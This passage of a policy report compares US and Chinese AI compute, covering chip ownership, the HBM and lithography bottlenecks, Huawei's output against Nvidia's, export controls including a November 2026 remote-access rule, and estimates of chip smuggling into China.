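|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Owned by five companies | Owned by all companies, without smuggled chips | 14 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | National total | National total | 9 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Located in the country | Located in the country | 7 to 1 |
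| Rhodium Group, scenarios for 2027 | Located in the country | Available to Chinese firms | 6 or 7 to 1 |
| Wu in Li, September 2026 | "Computing capacity" | "Computing capacity" | 2 to 1 |

The computing power Chinese developers can access is the most useful measure of what they can build this year. In a crisis, the amount located in China would matter more, since foreign owners or the US government could cut off rented chips. The US government has already begun to do this. Rhodium reports a new rule against Chinese developers renting American compute in overseas data centres.

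These figures go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, roughly twice what all Chinese companies combined owned at the end of 2025.

The ratio between the two countries has changed less than their totals. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the US share of compute capacity at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one. That is close to the later customs estimate, though the methods may differ.

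### What the two countries spend

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the 2026 spending of the biggest American technology companies at about $670 billion. There is no equally solid total for China, only rough ratios. Goldman Sachs projects that American cloud companies will spend about $1 trillion on capital investment in 2027, around eight times as much as their Chinese counterparts. An older comparison by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used public reports that American companies were spending about four times as much as Chinese ones on AI chips in 2025.

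Applying these ratios to the $670 billion would put Chinese spending somewhere between $80 billion and $170 billion. But the ratios cover different years and different kinds of spending, so this range is only a rough guide to the scale.

Company accounts give a poor picture of Chinese spending. A company that rents chips in Malaysia records the rent as a running cost, so it doesn't appear among its capital investments. Buyers of smuggled chips have good reason to hide what they paid. China's plan for 2026–30 includes a national network to connect scattered computing facilities, and the accounts of a few big internet companies would leave out whatever the state spends on it. Some Chinese chipmakers have published little about their sales, though ChinaTalk expects those that list their shares to disclose more.

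Even a reliable total in dollars would not directly show how much compute a country has. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that sanctions made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If American companies spend four times as much as Chinese companies, and Chinese companies pay 60% more for each unit of compute, American companies get 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6).

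Chinese developers also earn less from AI. According to Epoch AI, the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Companies such as Alibaba can pay for chips with income from their other businesses, but smaller developers have to persuade investors that the revenue will come.

### If China pooled its chips

A developer can train a model only on the chips it controls, so a country with many chips spread across companies might produce a weaker model than a country with fewer chips in one project. How chips are distributed matters more as training runs grow. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and that a single frontier model could need millions by 2030. China has enough chips for many training runs of GPT-4's size, but one that needed millions might take most of its supply.

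The AI Futures Project worked through this possibility in *Why America Wins*, a defence of its forecast that China would stay slightly behind. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China 15%, a ratio of five to one, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. It then supposed that China gathers most of its chips into one national project while American companies go on competing with each other:

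- China's project has 10% of the world's compute.
- The largest American project has 15–20%.
- The American advantage is therefore 1.5 to 2 times, down from 5.

The assumptions deliberately favor China: the United States enforces its export controls badly and barely pools its own compute, while China finishes most of its pooling by 2027.

Newer figures make the contest look closer if China pools its chips. ChinaTalk puts the computing power inside China at 1.8 million H100-equivalents. If China pooled two-thirds of that, the same proportion as in the forecast, the project would have 1.2 million. Five leading American developers were using 6.1 million at the end of 2025, or about 1.2 million each on average, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*. A pooled Chinese project could have matched that average, though not the largest developer. It might even have had more compute for research if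 it served few customers.

But the project would have had to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips of several generations, some of them smuggled, and they may not all work well together. American developers have also grown since then, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI therefore expects that the top developers may hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would concentrate American compute without any government plan.

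Pooling would also leave China with little compute for anything else. Parrack illustrates this with the nine-to-one ratio, counting China's compute as one unit and the United States' as nine. If China puts half its compute into research and an American developer matches that amount, the United States has 8.5 units left for running AI in businesses and the armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. RAND similarly argues that China's smaller total limits how widely it can deploy AI and how many research approaches it can try at once.

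There is little public sign that China has begun such a project. ChinaTalk's count lists separate projects abroad for ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, and Epoch AI's revenue study covers six leading Chinese firms rather than one national champion. Huawei's Horinger site holds less than 5% of the compute inside China. If the world's total is 20 million H100-equivalents, a project with a tenth of it would need about 25 sites of that size.

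The planned national network might make it easier to share chips between regions. Using them all on one model would be much harder, because it would require very fast connections between distant sites. The forecast had China starting to pool its chips in 2026 and nearly finishing by 2027. On the public evidence, China is behind that schedule, though a secret project is possible because outsiders can see little of its data centres.

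Chinese compute already seems less scattered than American compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, well below the national ratio of nine to one. If both figures are right, the Chinese developer's share of its country's compute is about 2.6 times as large as the American developer's share, even without a government-led merger.

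## How AI chips are made and where each country's supply could fail

American chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. China has companies at almost every stage of production, but they make far fewer chips, and their chips are weaker. The two countries could therefore run short for different reasons.

### From design to data centre

Designers such as Nvidia and Google plan a chip's circuits and leave the manufacturing to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. China's leading designer is Huawei, which sells its AI chips under the name Ascend.

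A foundry builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength and prints coarser patterns. A foundry can print finer patterns with a DUV machine by exposing the same layer several times, but this slows production and raises costs.

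A finished wafer holds dozens of dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the calculations. TSMC makes the dies for Nvidia's chips, mostly in Taiwan.

Ordinary memory can't supply a powerful die with data fast enough, so the leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked right beside the die. Three companies sell almost all of it. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, quotes estimates that SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%. SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, and Micron is American.

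The next stage, packaging, joins dies and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large dies with eight stacks of HBM. The finished chips go into servers, which go into a data centre that can power and cool them.

| Stage | Main suppliers for American developers | Main Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba |
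| Lithography machines | ASML | A few new makers of DUV machines |
| Dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

Memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of what four American designers spent on chip components in late 2025, up from 52% at the beginning of 2024. The dies made up about 14%.

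### China's lithography problem

China has no EUV machine that can make chips, but it has a prototype. Engineers built it with parts from older ASML machines and finished it in early 2025, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce (2025) summarised. It produced EUV light but no working chips. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype had still made none by August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

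The mirrors are one reason EUV is so hard to copy. ASML buys some of them from a single supplier, the German company Zeiss. According to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if one of these mirrors were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. Chinese suppliers reportedly can't make anything that smooth.

China has made more progress with DUV. It has started mass production of its own immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type of DUV machine, and planned to deliver them to major Chinese chipmakers in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). But according to James, China makes five lithography machines a year, while ASML makes 130. China still buys from ASML and accounted for about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026.

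China's leading foundry, SMIC, lacks EUV and so can't pack transistors as tightly as TSMC. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold advantage through 2030. SMIC's dies also use more energy for the same work, according to a teardown of a Huawei phone processor (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*).

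SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put it below 50% for SMIC and at 90% for TSMC on comparable processes. Yield falls steeply with size, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect:

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

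Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 mm² and an assumed yield of 70%. The same density of defects would give these yields for larger dies:

| Die | Area | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | 400 mm² | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 665 mm² | 18% |
| Close to the largest a machine can print | 800 mm² | 12% |

Foundries can often switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest, so actual yields are probably higher than this. But the formula may explain why Huawei made the dies of its newest chip 40% smaller. With the smaller dies, SMIC gets about twice as much usable silicon from each wafer, though each chip has less computing power.

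### Memory or foundry capacity?

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only just begun to produce modern HBM. By August 2026 it had made small quantities of HBM3E, which SK Hynix already sold in volume in 2024, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October, Popa relayed a Reuters report that only 20–30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. At those rates, CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers to make the same amount of working memory. One of Reuters' sources added that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like the previous generation in tests.

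CXMT planned to start limited production by the end of the year anyway, because Chinese chip designers can't get enough memory and some pay several times the normal price for it through unofficial channels. In September, Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

Analysts disagree about whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, identify foundry capacity as the limit, because 15 chip designers are competing for the same production lines. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). But SemiAnalysis, a research firm, expects SMIC's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and considers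 HBM the bottleneck. Epoch AI agrees, but notes that its estimates of Chinese output are too high if dies or packaging run out first.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei could make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, based on how many chips each source of memory could supply. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei expected the same number. Nvidia would sell about 5.9 million much more powerful chips, so Epoch AI puts the year's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% if every uncertainty goes in Huawei's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, separately estimated 5% for 2025, 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027.

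Less than a fifth of Huawei's 2026 chips use Chinese HBM. The last column below is based on each chip's peak rating, which is about half an H100's for the Ascend 950 and three-quarters for the older 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that China can make | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
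| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950PR shows how Huawei is coping with the memory shortage. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer token by token, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Huawei built the 950PR for the first stage, where slow memory does less harm, and saves its HBM for the 950DT.

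Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. This is lower than the 4% figure because that figure counts every Ascend chip, including those with foreign or slower memory. Chips with Chinese HBM equal about 0.5% of Nvidia's output in 2026, so counting only these chips, Huawei's share would double by 2028. If Huawei also kept making as many chips with slower memory as it does now, its share in 2028 would be about 1.4%.

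More memory would help less than one might expect. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that relies on Chinese HBM into two factors:

gap in output = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Chinese HBM production grows fast in this forecast, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's and deliver more compute per gigabyte of HBM. Even if Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2028, it would produce a ninth as much compute. Epoch AI also modeled an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as it can get at home, at a cost of over $40 billion. Huawei's compute output would then reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

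The 2028 forecast depends on the specifications of an Nvidia chip that doesn't exist yet, and recent reports suggest that Nvidia may cut its memory sharply. Huawei also does somewhat better when chips are compared by how fast they can move data, which matters a lot for running models. By that measure, its share rises from 1.4% in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. But Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so developers probably get less out of its chips than the ratings suggest. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

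### From memory stacks to finished chips

The estimate for the Ascend 910C shows how directly memory limits Chinese production. Chinese companies built up a stock of about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates how many chips Huawei could still make from them in 2026:

1. Huawei gets 80% of the stock, or 10.4 million stacks.
2. In late 2024 and 2025, it produces about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight.
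3. One package in five fails, and its memory is lost. Huawei therefore uses up 1.5 million stacks on the 910Bs and 6.1 million on the 910Cs.
4. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 work.

Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, because memory smuggled in during 2025 would have left part of the stock unused. This brings the total to 430,000 chips, with the computing power of about 330,000 H100s.

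The result is very sensitive to the failure rate in packaging. The stock left at the end of 2025 would have been enough for only 20,000 working chips if 40% of packages had failed, but 410,000 if 10% had failed. The smuggling figure is even less certain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls it speculative.

The exact size of Huawei's HBM stock is uncertain, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. After that, Chinese chip output will depend on HBM from CXMT and smugglers, and on chips that don't need HBM.

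### The case that China will catch up

Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei plans to launch its next Ascend chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026). *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that this is three quarters earlier than Huawei had planned. It also reports that the designer MetaX in May began mass-producing a chip with an entirely Chinese manufacturing process.

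Some analysts expect China's chip shortage to end soon. The investment research firm Bernstein forecasts that China's supply of AI chips could exceed domestic demand by 2028, as Wccftech reports. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts China one product generation behind in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and forecasts that CXMT will deliver the next generation in 2027.

Bernstein's forecast can be right even if China stays far behind in compute, because demand for Chinese chips depends on their price and on what else customers can buy. The Council on Foreign Relations instead expects a shortage that gets worse as models need more compute. For now, the price rises of September 2026 fit the Council's forecast better. Futurum's timetable also looks optimistic given CXMT's yields and test results.

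SMIC's growth is weaker evidence of rising AI processor output than it seems. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which SMIC credited to strong demand for AI-related chips. Its examples were controllers, specialty memory and power chips, which a data centre needs in addition to AI processors. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that SMIC's capacity rose 10% over a year, but that figure covers all its production lines, including those for much simpler chips.

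Huawei has a better chance of catching up by connecting more chips. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 Ascend chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Any chip in Nvidia's rack can exchange data with any other at full speed. In Huawei's system, data between distant chips passes through shared links that can get congested, so performance depends on how well the software keeps related work on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well this works.

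Price may help Huawei too. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about half as much as Nvidia's B300. At that price, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, although the B300 offers more than three times as much arithmetic. A Chinese company that mainly wants to run existing models might lose little by buying Huawei's chips, if it can get them.

In the longer run, Huawei hopes to make up for its lack of EUV by stacking dies vertically. Two layers of 5-nanometre-class circuits could fit as many transistors into the same area as a single, much more advanced layer. Chinese companies have long experience in packaging, and they can still buy most of the necessary tools abroad. But stacking lowers yield, because both dies have to work, and it makes heat harder to remove. Huawei is trying stacking on small phone processors first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia expects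 to stack its own, denser dies in 2028.

In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, China expands its HBM production 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030. This would let Huawei make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up to 20 times its current output but still less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China could therefore plausibly make enough chips for very large AI projects by 2030, but it would overtake American supply only if that supply were severely disrupted.

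### Memory, power and minerals in the United States

American developers are also short of chips. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, TSMC and the big HBM makers reported in 2026 that they couldn't meet demand for dies, memory or packaging, and some customers offered twice the usual price. Nvidia uses about half of the world's HBM. The United States has only one large HBM maker, Micron, so a disruption in South Korea would be serious even if Taiwan were unaffected.

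A worldwide memory shortage probably doesn't help China much relative to the United States, because American companies can outbid most other buyers and Chinese companies can't legally buy the best foreign HBM. It does help Chinese memory makers such as CXMT. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, notes that CXMT has gained market share as the large manufacturers shifted capacity to AI memory and prices rose. CXMT can invest the profits in HBM, although high prices for ordinary memory also give it a reason to keep making that.

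Electricity is the one input that China has in abundance. It has about 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly two and a half times the American total, and added 370 gigawatts in 2024, according to *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026), an essay comparing the two countries' shortages. Most of the addition was solar and wind, which on average produce well below their rated capacity. The Chinese government steers data centres towards western regions with surplus power.

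The American grid has much less spare capacity. PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, holds auctions to secure generating capacity in advance. Its latest auction reached the maximum price and still fell six gigawatts short of its reliability target, according to the same essay. Morgan Stanley forecasts an American shortfall of 47 gigawatts by 2028, even counting the gas turbines that developers install on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Residents who worry about electricity bills, water or noise can delay a project further by opposing its permits.

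Cheap power makes it easier for China to use less efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. If a lack of electricity kept half of Nvidia's 2026 output switched off, the other half would still have 13 times the computing power of everything Huawei made that year. American companies could also put some of the idle chips in other countries. The power shortage could still slow American developers considerably, and it would matter more for the competition if Chinese chip production grew as fast as the optimists expect.

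China also controls many of the raw materials that chipmakers need, as BOFIT points out. If it cut off exports, suppliers in places like Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would suffer first. China buys chips and equipment from them, so it would probably harm some of its own industry too.

### A blockade or war over Taiwan

A conflict over Taiwan would threaten far more of the American supply than any of these shortages. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents for 2026 all depend on dies from TSMC, and they represent more compute than the whole world had in May of that year. TSMC's factory in Arizona could reduce the loss if it kept running and its wafers could be packaged outside Taiwan.

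A rough calculation shows how such a crisis would affect the two countries. Epoch AI's figures put about 14.4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China. The calculation assumes that the United States gets no new chips, that China adds a million H100-equivalents a year from its own factories, and that no chips wear out.

| Length of the disruption | United States | China | Ratio |
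|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 14.4 million | 2 million | 7 to 1 |
| One year | 14.4 million | 3 million | 5 to 1 |
| Three years | 14.4 million | 5 million | 3 to 1 |

American developers would lose much more of their expected growth, since they would otherwise be adding many millions of H100-equivalents a year. But they would start with the larger stock, and China would need about 12 years to catch up if it added a million a year, or about one year if it added the 12–18 million of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. A crisis in the next few years would therefore mostly slow AI development in the United States. A long crisis that began around 2030 could put China ahead unless the American stock had grown a great deal by then, as it probably will have, because Nvidia's output is rising so fast.

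China might not be able to make even a million AI chips a year during a war. SMIC still uses foreign equipment that needs parts and maintenance, and Huawei's smuggled memory comes from South Korean manufacturers. Chinese developers could also lose access to the chips they rent abroad.

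## Export controls and the routes around them

Exporters need a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security to send China any AI chip above a certain performance level. The bureau decides which licences to grant, and it has rewritten its rules many times since 2022. Chinese companies have kept getting American chips by smuggling them, renting them in other countries and, when the rules allowed it, buying them.

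### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits to cover those chips too, and Nvidia responded by designing the H20.

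Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in any country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement. A Chinese company therefore couldn't buy advanced American chips for its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but it could rent them there from a non-Chinese company.

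In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control the chip trade almost everywhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, sorted countries into tiers and also covered the weights of some AI models. Countries in the middle tier, such as Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, could each import up to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). The caps would have made it harder to pass chips on to China. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

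The Trump administration changed course several times on direct chip sales to China. It required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted that restriction in July. In December it allowed sales of the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse such licences with a case-by-case review. The rule's conditions limit shipments of a chip to China to half the volume that American customers receive. Chinese buyers must also screen their customers to prevent banned organisations from using the chips remotely.

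### The rule of November 2026

Renting chips remotely was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In a rental, the chips stay where they are, and the customer only sends data and receives results.

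An interim final rule largely ends this for big customers. It took effect on 19 November 2026, before the public could comment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries.

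Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). The bureau calculates a chip's TPP like this:

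TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Chips can usually do twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length gives a similar result at either precision. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

- TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- H100s at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

That is very little compute for frontier AI. The training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP described earlier, which takes eight weeks on 100,000 H100s, would take about 20 years on 760 H100s. But university groups and small companies in China can still rent enough compute for experiments.

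The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips at each of many unconnected sites. This would be nearly useless for training one large model but could work for serving users. It is unclear how regulators will decide which sites count as linked, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise the question before comments close in January 2027.

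Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the Commerce Secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in those countries would pass chips on. Qualifying American companies don't need the new licence for their own data centres in the five countries, which gives them an advantage over local competitors.

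The rule had effects within weeks. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

Export controls leave a large gap because chips that stay in the United States don't need an export licence. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

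### Smuggling

Smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks ordinary. A little-known company in Southeast Asia orders more servers than it seems to need, and brokers send them on to China under false descriptions. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million of servers declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Gigabyte shipped another server, with banned Nvidia chips, to Malaysia, and it later turned up in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*.

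Selling such chips is legal inside China, where they can fetch one and a half to two times the original price. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) reports that Chinese financing documents show the AI developer Moonshot renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

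Public records confirm only a small part of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. National estimates run to billions of dollars, so they depend mostly on assumptions about what such records miss.

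Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes the most detailed attempt. It estimates the number of smuggled chips twice, once from the exporting side and once from the Chinese market:

1. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left for China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI discounts each case for doubtful evidence and for chips that may never have arrived. It then assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling comes to light, with a plausible range of 10–80%. This gives a median of 530,000.
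2. Journalists and researchers have counted sellers of banned chips in China and asked how much they sell. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the volume per seller and adds chips that buyers obtain without these sellers. This gives a median of 700,000.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, because the same evidence implies eight times as much smuggling at a rate of 10% as at 80%. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on data about tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

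Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. One is Supermicro, an American server maker whose employees are accused of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that denies smuggling.

Customs data can be used to estimate smuggling without relying on cases where someone was caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* bases its estimate on the mismatch described earlier between Chinese and Malaysian records. At the Supermicro servers' price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate covers only one route, and only the shipments that Chinese customs recorded as coming from Malaysia.

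Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis compare the number of AI chips leaving manufacturers with the number they can find in data centres outside China, and conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Their public evidence again comes from customs data. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China, because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it shipped them. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figure.

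Ordinary servers, which are legal to export, fall into the same customs category as servers with AI chips. Servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues infer from those prices that many of the machines contain AI chips. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check the total.

| Estimate | Period | Amount | Rough H100-equivalents |
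|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2025), a US think tank | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 100,000 |
| Juniewicz, Malaysian route only | 2024–25 | $3 billion | 170,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 660,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts | 1.1 million or more |

The last conversion assumes 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including its server and cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the true figure could be well above a million.

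The estimates are more compatible than they look because they cover different periods. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in 2026 alone. At the Supermicro price, that would buy about 600,000 H100-equivalents and bring Epoch AI's total to almost 1.3 million. The agreement between the older estimates is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI adapted its market calculation from CNAS's and ChinaTalk's lower figure for smuggled chips also started from CNAS's work.

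### Renting and buying

Chinese developers can get the same computing power by renting chips outside China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, built AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Fortune (2025). Carrying the data on drives avoids sending huge datasets over the internet.

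Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The share in ChinaTalk's count, described earlier, is half.

Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, so nobody outside those companies knows the real amount. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that could be available after American developers have rented their share, not a likely value. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't find out the amount either unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers. The November rule requires data centres to check who owns their customers, which may produce better numbers.

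Parekh (2026), in *AI*, argues that the Malaysian data centres were part of a system the US government had chosen, and that treating them as a trick is misleading. The November rule is the first large test of Washington's power to cut off rented chips.

Licensed sales have been small so far. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the 11 months after Washington allowed their sale. The American conditions may have slowed deliveries, but Beijing has also limited purchases. Epoch AI notes that China restricted imports of the H20 after the US government lifted its own restriction on the chip in July 2025.

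### How enforcement failed at Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. US officials suspected that it had also sent some to China and asked Nvidia to check.

According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but couldn't find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips. If that is right, Epoch AI's list of documented cases shrinks by up to 40%.

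The US government relied on a seller to inspect one of the seller's own largest customers in Southeast Asia. Such an inspection also shows only where chips are that day, and servers in a warehouse are easy to move.

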